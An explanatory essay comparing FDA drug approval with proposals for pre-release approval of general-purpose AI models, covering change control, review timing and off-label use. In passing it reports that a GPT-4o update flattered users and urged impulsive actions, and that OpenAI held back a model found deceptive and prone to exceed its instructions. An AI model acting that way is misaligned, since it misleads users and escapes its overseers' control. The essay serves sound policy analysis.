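# Where drug approval fits general-purpose AI models and where it does not

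## How drug approval works and who has proposed it for AI

In drug approval, a government agency decides whether a company may sell a medicine. In the United States the agency is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and most other countries have a similar agency. The company runs and pays for the tests and submits the results, and it may not sell the drug until the agency approves it. Over the past decade lawyers, AI researchers and, in 2026, a senior White House official have suggested handling powerful AI in the same way. Most of them have in mind general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from broad data and can do many tasks, most of which the developer did not choose in advance.

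People who call for "an FDA for AI" want different things. Some want the whole drug approval system, with staged trials and a regulator that can refuse approval. Others seem to want little more than a review by someone outside the company before a model is released. Telling these proposals apart takes some knowledge of how drug approval works.

### The path a drug takes

A company first tests a promising drug in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to people, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, manufacturing details and the plan for the first trial. The trial may start if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics board has also agreed. A drug is therefore reviewed well before it can be sold, and some people want a similar early review for AI.

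Testing in humans runs in three phases. Phase I usually takes 20 to 80 people, most often healthy volunteers, and establishes how the body handles the drug and which doses are toxic. Phase II tests the drug in at most a few hundred patients who have the disease, looking for first signs that it works. In Phase III, the most expensive phase, several hundred to several thousand patients receive either the new drug or a comparison, which may be a placebo or an existing treatment, and are usually assigned at random. The company has to name in advance the endpoint, which is the outcome used to judge the drug, because otherwise it could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that came out well. The endpoint may be an outcome patients care about, such as survival, but it is often a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as tumour size that stands in for that outcome and shows up sooner.

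The company then sends its data to the FDA in a new drug application. Vaccines and other biological products go through a similar process under a different name. FDA staff re-analyse the trials, and inspectors visit factories. The law requires the company to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug is effective. That phrase sets a low standard in most American administrative law but a high one in drug law, because Congress defined it in 1962 as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug has the effect its label claims. For decades the FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean two trials. Since 1997 the statute has also let it accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence.

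The FDA must also refuse a drug if the company has not shown, through adequate tests, that it is safe for the use on its label. Every drug can cause harm, so in practice reviewers ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks for a given group of patients. A chemotherapy that makes people very ill can be approved to treat a lethal cancer, but would not be approved to treat headaches.

A drug's label lists the indication (the disease and the group of patients for which the FDA has approved the drug), the dose and the known risks. The company may promote the drug only for uses the label covers, but doctors may prescribe it for other uses.

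After approval, the company must report adverse events, meaning any harm that follows use of the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. The FDA can order further trials (called Phase IV), demand new warnings, inspect factories and take the drug off the market. The company must also go back to the FDA before making any important change to the drug.

### Required testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives the most useful account so far of what would carry over from drug approval to another industry. Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a long history of the FDA. The paper defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before a further activity, such as selling, and then uses the resulting data to decide whether the firm may go ahead.

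Drug approval combines required experiments with the government's power to refuse entry to the market, and both parts matter. A government can demand test results without claiming any power to refuse, as President Biden did in his 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of certain models to report some of their results to the government, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A government can also control entry to a market without relying on experiments, as it does with many ordinary licences.

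The required tests and the regulator's power to refuse approval reinforce each other. A firm needs particular results to win approval, so the regulator can set rules for how to run the tests and expect firms to follow them. The regulator's standard is probably also higher than the one the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Most of the system's cost comes from these experiments, and relatively little from the agency's decision. Carpenter and Ezell also describe a longer-term incentive. Drug companies earn more from their newest products than from old ones, partly because patents run out, so even a rich company has reason to behave well now because it depends on how the regulator will treat its next application. AI developers seem to have a similar incentive, perhaps a stronger one, since they replace their leading models within months.

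Approval regulation only works in certain surroundings, though, and Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that hold for medicines:

- There is an identifiable product. The FDA regulates the molecule even more than the company, and the law helps by defining what counts as a new drug. The experiences of thousands of patients add up to evidence only because they all took the same thing.
- There are identifiable firms. Drug development is costly, and a company has to claim its patent openly to profit from it, so regulators generally know who is doing the work.
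- Tests exist that measure known risks. Reviewers know where to look for most of the trouble. Liver damage is the standard case: researchers have studied it for decades, have ways to measure it, and can put probabilities on it from large samples.
- Testing is visible. A clinical trial involves registration with the FDA, hospitals, funders and outside statisticians, and it would be hard to hide. (Visibility does not guarantee that the work gets done. In a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies five years later.)
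- Development is visible. Insurers will not pay for a drug that is on no approved list, and drug enforcement agencies pursue illegal manufacture. The edges leak, as the markets in dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis show.
- The structure of the industry supports all of this. The number of drug companies is manageable, and smaller still for any one disease. Doctors, who have professional standards of their own, stand between the product and the user.

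The law itself partly created several of these conditions. Trials are visible because companies must register a drug before they test it in people, and a "new drug" is a clear unit because a statute defines it. If AI lacks some condition today, that may be because nobody has yet built the institution that would create it, so its absence is a weak reason to dismiss the analogy quickly.

### How developers make and release a general-purpose model

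A developer starts with pre-training. It gathers an enormous body of text, code and often images, and has the model repeatedly predict the next fragment, adjusting the model's weights after each attempt to improve later predictions. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are the product in a fairly literal sense, because anyone with a copy can run the model. For the largest models, pre-training uses thousands of specialised chips in a data centre for weeks or months. The developer doesn't specify in advance which abilities the model should gain. A model that learns to predict writing about chemistry, software and law picks up some ability in each, and the developer finds out how much by testing.

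The next step is fine-tuning, further training that changes the existing weights at a small fraction of the original cost. It turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions and holds a conversation. Developers also use it to teach the model to refuse certain requests, which is one of the safeguards, or measures meant to stop people from using a model for harm. Filters on inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and rules about who gets access are safeguards outside the weights.

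The developer or a customer may build a scaffold around the model, software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts at a task. A scaffold can turn the same weights into an agent, a model set up to take a series of actions in computer systems with little human direction. A chatbot that drafts emails and an agent that logs into a company's servers may run on identical weights.

Models also differ in how they are released. A hosted model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and people use it over the internet. The developer can monitor use, tighten filters quickly, or switch the model off. It can also start with a few selected partners and widen access later. With an open-weight model, the developer posts the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The download doesn't include the developer's filters or monitoring. Other people then make derivative models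 by fine-tuning the weights, merging them with others, compressing them, or training a new model on the original's outputs.

The six conditions fit AI fairly well where they concern firms, at least for the most advanced models. The original developers are few and well known, and Carpenter and Ezell expect the rising cost of training to keep the number of leading companies small, which would help a regulator. But they worry that better algorithms make it cheaper to reach a given level of ability, and that cheap fine-tuning lets small organisations alter a model in ways that matter. The businesses that deploy models often did not build them, and may lack the expertise or access to test them properly. AI developers also have few of the reporting systems that develop in industries under long supervision. In banking, for example, American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, and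 regulators follow hundreds of indicators at each bank every quarter.

A large AI training run needs so much computing power that whoever rents out the data centre can probably detect it, even if the developer reports nothing. Drug development has no close parallel to this. Training would be harder to detect if the developer were abroad, under a government that does not ask about it. Unlike a failed drug, which rarely hurts anyone, a model that its developer has decided not to release can be dangerous before any sale, because thieves can copy its weights.

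Carpenter and Ezell judge that the hardest conditions to meet are enforcing rigorous tests and measuring catastrophic risk, for which there are no established indicators. They do not conclude that approval cannot work for AI. Drug regulation began in 1906 with no power to veto medicines and took most of a century to reach its present form.

### The proposals up to 2024

Andrew Tutt, an American lawyer, made an early and much-cited proposal for a federal agency to regulate algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms*, which he circulated in 2016, before today's kind of language model existed. The agency would sort algorithms by how hard they are to predict and explain, develop standards for testing them, and require approval before sale only for the most complex and dangerous ones.

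The idea reached Congress in May 2023, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus testified at a Senate hearing on AI. He suggested, among other rules, an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would evaluate "large-scale deployment, balancing risks and benefit" (quoted in Carpenter and Ezell). On its face, this would require approval rather late. A company could train a model and try it out without permission, and would need approval only before offering it to millions of people.

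Later that year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, published a much more detailed scheme, *Safe before sale* (2023), by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop. They proposed approval gates at several points in a model's development and deployment, where developers would have to show that the model is safe. Carpenter and Ezell also cite them as suggesting that a regulator may want to approve the actions of the businesses that deploy a model as well as those of its developer, since these businesses may choose their own monitoring and guardrails.

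Two more followed in 2024. The AI Now Institute, a policy group in New York, held a meeting of experts on the FDA and published *Lessons from the FDA for AI*. The report studies the FDA more than it proposes a system for AI. It emphasizes what the approval process has produced besides refusals, such as evidence that products work and a shared body of knowledge about drugs. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes a more detailed system, which would cover only the largest AI projects and require approval at two main points, before a large training run and again before deployment.

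By then the proposals differed most over when a developer should need approval. The choice depends on which harms one fears. Requiring approval before wide deployment suits harms that grow with the number of users. It does not prevent someone from stealing the weights, or a model from doing damage inside the company's own network, so people who worry about those harms want approval required before training.

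Opposition also formed quickly, much of it from libertarian writers and organisations, who argued that self-regulation and lawsuits could deal with the harms. Carpenter and Ezell answer that medicine and other fields have both approval and liability, so the usefulness of liability does not settle whether AI should also require approval.

### Washington takes up the phrase, and drops it

For two years this was mostly an argument among researchers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit software flaws. The news alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, and the administration began considering new rules for AI, though it had set out to minimise regulation.

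On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order on how to evaluate advanced models before release. He wanted such models released only after they had gone through a process and "been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body inside the Commerce Department, had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. Companies took part by agreement, and CAISI had no power to block a release.

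Hassett's comparison did not last long. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) describes reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played it down inside the administration. Under a leaked draft of the order, developers would voluntarily give the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. The draft expressly said that nothing in it should be read as creating a licence. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), and told reporters that the order could have been a "blocker" to America's lead over China.

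The president signed a revised version on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order is mostly about cybersecurity, but part of it covers new AI models. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. The order disclaims any authority to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

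The order's 30-day period comes before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, whom the developer and the government may choose together. Press accounts, including Prairie Public's, described it as a period before release to the public, which might get the model much later than those partners, or never.

This is not approval regulation as Carpenter and Ezell define it, because no developer has to submit to a test and no official can refuse a model because of its test results. Biden's order at least made some reporting compulsory. This arrangement also has a far narrower scope than drug review, since only a model's cyber abilities determine whether it is covered. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), the Congressional Research Service pointed to the gaps that would open if major developers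 declined to take part or if 30 days proved too short.

Görgen objects to the comparison on other grounds. Congress created the FDA, the public can comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court. An intelligence agency works in secret by default, and its job is to protect the country rather than to tell users whether a product is safe. He was writing about the withdrawn draft, but the signed order kept the NSA's central role, so the objection still applies.

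Some evidence suggests that the government has more of a veto in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration, separately from the order, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cited a delay in the rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and argued that the order might have created an FDA for AI in practice. It complained that nobody outside knew what had made the models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. If that is right, the arrangement resembles the FDA only in its power to hold a product back, since a drug company knows roughly what result it needs before it starts a Phase III trial.

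### Hinton's version

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has revived the comparison with drug approval. On a podcast covered in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* (8 October 2026), he said that a drug company has to do "about $1 billion worth of work" to convince the FDA before it sells anything, and that such a process "seems like the very least we should have for AI". The week before, OpenAI had held back a new model after tests found it deceptive and prone to exceed its instructions. OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas Hinton wants a federal regulator to make it.

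He was more specific in a Guardian interview published on 3 November. *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, in Tom's Guide, reports him saying that companies should have to give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that a model "does more good than harm before it is released". He cited thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, to argue that releasing a product and suing afterwards is the wrong way round, which answers those who would leave AI to the courts. Libnanews, a Lebanese outlet, reported that he was proposing an international authority, but in the quoted passage he mentions only an independent one and takes the American FDA as the model.

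In October Hinton had asked for proof of safety. "More good than harm" is closer to the FDA's standard for medicines, and it is harder to show for a general-purpose model than for a drug. Drug reviewers can weigh benefit against harm because the label specifies the patients, disease and dose. Libnanews makes much the same point about Hinton's proposal, arguing that people use one model for very different tasks and connect it to new tools after release, so a favourable verdict covers only the uses and conditions examined.

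## What exactly is approved when a model keeps changing

Approval of a model covers only the version that reviewers examined, but developers keep changing their models after release. Drug companies change their products too, though usually less often, and American law specifies in detail which changes need the FDA's permission.

A drug approval covers more than the active ingredient. The company's new drug application (NDA) also specifies the dose, the form (such as a tablet or an injection), the inactive ingredients, the manufacturing process, the factories and the label. *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, a regulation in the government's online code (the eCFR), requires the company to tell the FDA about every change to those conditions beyond any variation the application already allowed. How and when the company must do so depends on how much harm the change could do.

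A company needs FDA approval before it sells an altered drug if the change has a "substantial potential" to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that could affect safety or effectiveness. Such changes include most changes to the recipe, even to the inactive ingredients, and changes in synthesis that might leave different impurities. The company files a supplement to its application, with data from studies of the change. If the potential for harm is moderate, the company still files a supplement, but it may start selling the altered drug after 30 days unless the FDA replies that the change needs approval first or that information is missing. If the FDA later rejects the change, it can order the company to stop selling the altered drug. For a minor change, such as removing an ingredient that only colours the pill, the company only has to describe the change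 in its next annual report.

A few changes can take effect as soon as the FDA receives the supplement. A company that learns of a new danger can usually strengthen the warnings on its label this way, since waiting would not help patients. AI developers would want the same exception, because many of their urgent changes are safety fixes.

The regulation expressly defines, for one class of applications, when a changed drug becomes a different drug. These are applications that rely partly on studies the applicant did not run. A change of active ingredient, route into the body or dosage form makes a different drug, which the company cannot add by supplement, but a change of strength alone does not make a different drug.

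All this depends on someone predicting, before the change, how much harm it could do. For a pill, chemistry helps a great deal. Removing a dye is very unlikely to alter what the drug does to the heart, and a chemist can measure impurities directly. Predictions about changes to a language model are much less reliable.

### Getting changes approved in advance

A drug company can ask the FDA to approve a protocol for a certain type of manufacturing change before making it. The protocol sets out how the company will study the change and which results would be acceptable. If the FDA approves it, later changes of that type may need less review.

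Device law goes further, which suits medical software because manufacturers revise it so often. Section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with its device. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without the new submission that each would otherwise require.

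The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out what the agency expects from makers of AI devices, and the August 2025 reissue keeps the same basic structure. A plan describes each intended change and assesses the benefits and risks of making the changes. It also includes a protocol for gathering data, retraining the software, testing it against pass marks set in advance, and releasing the update.

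Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs. It might plan to retrain the software every year on new photographs of the same kind, and to release each new version only if it misses no more cancers than the original on a set of test images. The FDA can judge that plan because it knows what the software is for and what counts as a mistake.

In its 2024 guidance, the FDA recommends that these plans cover a limited number of specific changes, all of which the manufacturer can test, and the device must stay within its intended use. The agency thinks it would struggle to judge most changes to a device's indications in advance. A manufacturer that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need a new submission, and if it makes the change without a required submission, the FDA can seize the product or go to court. The FDA will also consider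 plans for software that updates itself automatically. But as of November 2024 it had not authorised any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive, although it had accepted change plans under all three main routes to market.

Congress wrote two useful protections into section 515C. First, a device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't win approval for a deficient product by promising to fix it later. Second, a manufacturer that brings a device to market by showing it is substantially equivalent to an earlier one must compare it with the version of the earlier device that the FDA originally reviewed, not a version later changed under a plan. Without this rule, a long series of small changes could lead to a product very different from anything the FDA had examined.

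### The weights or the whole system

To write similar rules for AI, a regulator would have to define the approved product. The narrowest definition is the weights. A regulator could check that two copies are identical by comparing digital fingerprints, which makes the weights about as definite as a molecule. But hardly anyone uses the weights alone. ChatGPT, for example, combines them with a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before each conversation), filters, tools such as web search, and the scaffold that connects them. The developer can change any of these without changing the weights, and the product may then behave quite differently.

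Approving the whole system would cover what people actually use, but many more changes would count as changes to the approved product. There would also be many more products to approve, since many businesses build on the same weights with their own prompts and tools. A regulator would learn rather little from approving OpenAI's chatbot about a bank's customer-service agent that runs on the same model. Carpenter and Ezell note that when a regulator receives an incident report about one system, it needs to know how far the finding applies to others, which gets harder as the variants multiply.

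The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers a compromise. Developers can voluntarily sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models and not to the systems people build from them, but signatories agree that their assessments should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the other software a model may become part of and the computing power available when it runs. This seems sensible, because the developer is responsible for the weights but also has to consider the conditions in which people will use them. It leaves open how much those conditions can change before the developer needs to assess the model again.

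### When a change makes a new product

A regulator could require a new approval whenever there is any change to a model's weights, its further training exceeds a set amount of computing power, its measured capability rises, or its developer gives it a new version number. An update that went wrong in 2025 is a good test of all four rules.

On 24 and 25 April that year, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic in that it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

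OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Results from its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to release the update.

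This is how the four rules would apply to that update, to a changed filter and to a new tool:

| New approval needed after | GPT-4o update | Changed filter | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Training above a compute threshold | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| A rise in measured capability | Probably not | Only if testers include the filter | Only if testers include the tool |
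| A new version number | No | No | Only if the developer renames the model |

A rule requiring approval for every change to a model's weights would have covered the update, along with many harmless ones. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024, and each involved new training. The same rule would not have covered the change to the system prompt on Sunday night, although it altered the product for a huge number of people. That change was a repair, but a developer can also do damage by changing a system prompt. The rule would also need an exception for returning to an approved version; otherwise, OpenAI would have needed permission to undo its mistake.

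Training compute is easy to count, and the developer knows it before a run begins. It is a reasonable way to identify large new models, but it works poorly for identifying important changes to existing ones. Fine-tuning uses so little compute compared with the original training that a threshold high enough to exclude routine work would almost certainly exclude the GPT-4o update as well. Adding a tool may not require any training. The EU also uses a compute threshold for outsiders who modify a model, which raises separate problems.

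Measured capability is closer to what most people worry about, at least for dangers like cyberattacks. If a developer connects a model to software for scanning computer networks, the weights stay the same, but the model may now be able to break into systems it couldn't reach before. Testers would see this if they ran the model with the tool attached, and they might detect the effect of a better scaffold the same way. A loosened filter is harder to handle because it lets more people use the model's abilities without changing them, so testers would have to examine the product with its filters as well as the model without them.

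The GPT-4o update mostly changed how the model treated people, which a capability test would probably have missed. A regulator could widen the rule to cover measured behaviour, but any rule that relies on test results will miss changes that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI was not measuring the behaviour that went wrong.

Version numbers are the weakest basis for defining what is approved, since the developer chooses them. GPT-4o kept its name through repeated updates. A company that wanted to avoid review could stop announcing new versions, though it would lose some publicity.

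A combination would work better than any of these alone. A regulator could use compute to identify new models, then sort later changes by their potential for harm, as drug law does. A developer would need approval before loosening an important filter or giving a model control of other computer systems, but could tighten a filter immediately and tell the regulator afterwards. The EU Code already has a similar system for testing. Signatories choose trigger points, which may depend on elapsed time, training compute, wider user access or what the model can access and do. At each one they run lighter tests, then move to a fuller assessment if the results warrant it.

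Even this arrangement might have let the GPT-4o update through. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle", so it would probably have filed it as a moderate or minor change. Reviewers with 30 days to object would have seen good test results and happy users. The only warning in the file would have been some expert testers' unease, if OpenAI had included it. The fault became clear within about two days of release. OpenAI concluded that no launch is "small" and promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. That is a good lesson for the company, but a regulator that treated no launch as small would have to review every update.

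### What a ten-month review would mean

The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug application in ten months. At the rate it updated GPT-4o in the model's first year, OpenAI would have made about four major updates in that time. New generations of models arrive almost as quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A ten-month review starting then would have ended in December, but Anthropic had released both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 by late September.

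Task horizons are one way to measure how far models advance during a review. A model's task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If the best models' horizons double every four months, a ten-month review spans two and a half doublings, or about 5.7-fold growth. A review that began when the best models had one-hour horizons would end when their horizons exceeded five and a half hours. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If doubling took seven months, horizons would grow about 2.7-fold during the review.

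A model's weights don't change while it waits for approval, so the wait alone doesn't make test results on them out of date. The delay mainly leaves users with an old model when they could have had a much better one, and lets developers outside the regulator's reach pull ahead. Someone who thinks capabilities are growing dangerously fast may see the slower pace as a benefit, so calculating the size of the delay can't settle whether it is worthwhile.

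An AI regulator also doesn't have to copy the FDA's timetable. If horizons double every four months, they would grow by about 70% during the 90 days of government access in the withdrawn American draft order, and by about 19% during the 30 days in the signed one. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump, called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could comply without delaying their releases. If the regulator followed drug law and required only notice for most later changes to an approved model, many of those changes would need even less time.

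### Letting some successors skip review

A regulator can also save time by leaving some new models out. Sacks wrote that people in the discussions he took part in had agreed that the order was meant only for models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not for incremental new versions of existing models. This is his account of the discussions, not the text of the order.

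Ignoring version numbers makes sense, but nobody can be sure a model is a step change without testing it. The government or the developer would therefore have to run at least a quick test on models that turn out to be ordinary. Several modest improvements can also add up to a large one without any single release standing out. Device law deals with that problem by requiring manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, and an AI regulator could require the same of developers.

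The EU Code develops this idea further. Signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless they cannot find any after reasonable efforts or the model is already proven comparably safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" is also exempt from the duty to publish summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

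*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the clause with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. If a company trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and then applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can rely on its Opus work for Sonnet too. This seems reasonable when the company starts with its most capable model and works down. It is riskier when a company argues that a new, stronger model is close enough to an old one to rely on the earlier work.

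Whether a model is similar enough to another to qualify for the exemption depends on benchmark results and on features such as architecture, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The article adds that a developer usually has this information only about its own models, so the exemption probably helps established companies more than newcomers. Benchmarks and architecture are also limited guides to behaviour. By those measures, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o would probably have looked very similar to the version it replaced.

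### How far change plans would help

Approving plans for updates in advance could remove much of the remaining delay. A developer would submit a plan with its model, listing the updates it expected to make and the tests each would have to pass. It could then release those updates on its own schedule.

This should work well for some parts of an AI product, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The plan could let the developer retrain the filter as often as it liked, provided each new version caught at least as many dangerous requests in a secret test set and refused no more than a stated share of ordinary biology questions. Like the skin cancer software, the filter has a specified purpose, so a reviewer can tell what would count as a failure.

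The model behind the filter has no such purpose. Under device law, the FDA relies on a product's intended use to decide which errors matter, which people the test data should represent and when a change has gone too far. OpenAI described its GPT-4o updates as changes to personality and helpfulness. A developer could propose a plan for changes of that kind, but no list of tests would show that the product remained safe in everything people do with it, and the FDA would presumably reject the plan as too vague. If a regulator had accepted such a plan with the tests OpenAI was using at the time, it would have approved the April update in advance. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer generally has to submit an authorised plan for review again to revise it.

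A plan might still have helped. The FDA expects manufacturers to explain how they will tell users about changes and, where applicable, how they will monitor the product in use, and OpenAI admitted that it had given too little information in its release notes. A plan could also have settled in advance what to do when expert testers have doubts but the metrics look fine. OpenAI had to decide that just before a launch and, by its own account, decided wrongly.

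A regulator could also base approval on limits for particular dangers instead of on intended use. The developer could then change its model freely as long as tests after each change showed that its ability to, for example, break into computer systems stayed within a stated limit. The EU Code partly resembles this approach. Its signatories define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, which could give a regulator some warning.

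Such limits could keep known dangers within bounds while developers released updates at their usual pace, if the tests were good enough. They would not address sycophancy or any other fault that nobody had listed. A regulator that wanted to vouch for the whole product, as the FDA does for a drug, would still need to know what the product was for.

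## Approval without a fixed use, population or endpoint

The FDA approves a drug as safe and effective for a particular use. A company that wants to sell a migraine drug has to show that the drug relieves migraine in people who get migraines, at the dose on the label. Nobody tests whether the drug is good for people in general, and no trial could establish that. A general-purpose AI model has no such fixed use, which makes almost every step of a drug-style trial difficult.

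### How a trial gets its answer

Patients who take a new drug may improve, or seem to, for reasons other than the drug. Some would have recovered anyway, some improve because they expect to, and hopeful doctors may see improvement that isn't there. *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out how a trial should separate the drug's effect from these influences. In the migraine case, the company must make sure that participants really get migraines. It normally assigns them at random to the drug or the comparison so that the groups are alike in age and severity. It measures the result in a well-defined way, perhaps by counting the patients whose pain has gone after two hours. The drug itself must have a standard identity and strength, or the results would mean little.

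The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) describes the aim of a trial as comparing what happened to patients with what would have happened to the same patients under a different treatment. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so the comparison group is used to estimate the second. The company should define the comparison before the trial begins, including how it will treat people who stop taking the drug or add another.

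Safety also depends on the use, since reviewers weigh a drug's risks against its benefits under the conditions on the label. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) adds that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

### What changes for a general-purpose model

Without an indication, a reviewer has no particular benefit to weigh against the harms. If a model invents a reference in one answer out of fifty, that hardly matters to someone looking for ideas for a novel, but it could ruin a legal brief. A drug reviewer would treat these as separate indications and might approve only the first. In its report on the FDA, the AI Now Institute observed that makers of general-purpose systems are much less likely to make specific, easily tested claims. It also thought that clear evidence of AI's specific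 benefits was lacking.

Hinton's test, that a model should do more good than harm, would require a regulator to add up the good and harm from all these uses. The total would depend heavily on how many people used the model for each purpose, so the regulator would have to forecast those numbers as well as judge the model's quality.

Finding a representative sample is also difficult. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that trial participants reflect the people who will take the drug, including how ill they are. For a model, testers need a sample of tasks as well as of people. The developer of a hosted model can draw on records of how people used its earlier models. But people may do different things with a more capable model, and a sample of ordinary conversations would contain very few of the users who worry regulators most. The developer of an open-weight model may have no such records.

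Testers would also have to choose whether to compare a model with no AI, a search engine, the developer's previous model or a human expert, and the result would depend on that choice. A chatbot's medical advice might look good compared with a web search but poor compared with a doctor's advice. The previous model is the most convenient choice and probably the most misleading. The federal regulation on drug trials warns that if a new drug performs about as well as an existing one, either both work or neither does. Similarly, finding that a new model is no more dangerous than the previous one is reassuring only if somebody has shown that the previous one was safe.

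The dose of a general-purpose model is also unclear. An agent that can try a task a thousand times is in some sense a stronger dose than a chatbot that answers once, but nobody sets the number of attempts the way a doctor sets the dose of a drug.

### Drugs that doctors use beyond the evidence

This contrast is less clear in practice, because doctors can prescribe drugs off-label, meaning outside the approved uses. They can do this because the FDA traditionally has not regulated the practice of medicine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*, more than half of cancer drug use is off-label, often because specialists adopt new uses before the label includes them. Doctors also give children drugs that companies tested only in adults.

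In 2001, about 21% of American prescriptions across all major types of drug were off-label, and 73% of those lacked scientific evidence. *Patient-reported Outcomes as a Source of Evidence in Off-Label Prescribing* quotes these figures from *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, which used data on 160 common drugs. Although the figures are old, they suggest that a good deal of medicine relies on uses nobody has properly tested. Someone could fairly propose a similar arrangement for AI, with approval for a few tested uses and freedom for users to judge the rest.

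But off-label prescribing has limits that most AI use lacks. The drug has already been through trials for at least one use, so doctors know roughly what dose is toxic and which side effects to expect. A doctor who knows the patient makes the decision and may be sued over it. *On-Label or Off-Label?*, which is about repurposing existing medicines for cancer, calls this legal risk a major hurdle for physicians and says that some countries do not support paying for off-label use. BioSpace's *The Common, yet Unspoken, Practice of Off-Label Drug Prescribing* warns patients that American insurers may also refuse to pay.

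Limits on what drug companies may promote have weakened. Harvard Health's *What “off-label” use of a drug really is* describes two federal court rulings that opened the way for off-label promotion. One involved a salesman who had suggested a narcolepsy drug to doctors for insomnia and Parkinson's disease, without evidence that it worked for either.

Most people use chatbots directly, without a professional in the role that doctors play for drugs. The AI Now Institute argues that doctors and insurers form a second line of defence when drug regulators are not rigorous enough, and that AI has no similar set of professional duties. Existing duties do cover some uses, so a lawyer who files a brief written by a chatbot is still responsible for it. But a teenager who asks the same chatbot about medication gets the answer with no professional in between.

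Off-label use does not turn out especially well in medicine either. *Patterns and predictors of off-label prescription of psychiatric drugs* cites several studies that found more adverse reactions when doctors prescribed drugs off-label than when they kept to approved uses. Some of the difference may be because patients who get drugs off-label are already sicker. Even so, medicine's record with off-label use is weak support for a system in which nearly every use would be off-label and few users would have a doctor.

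### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

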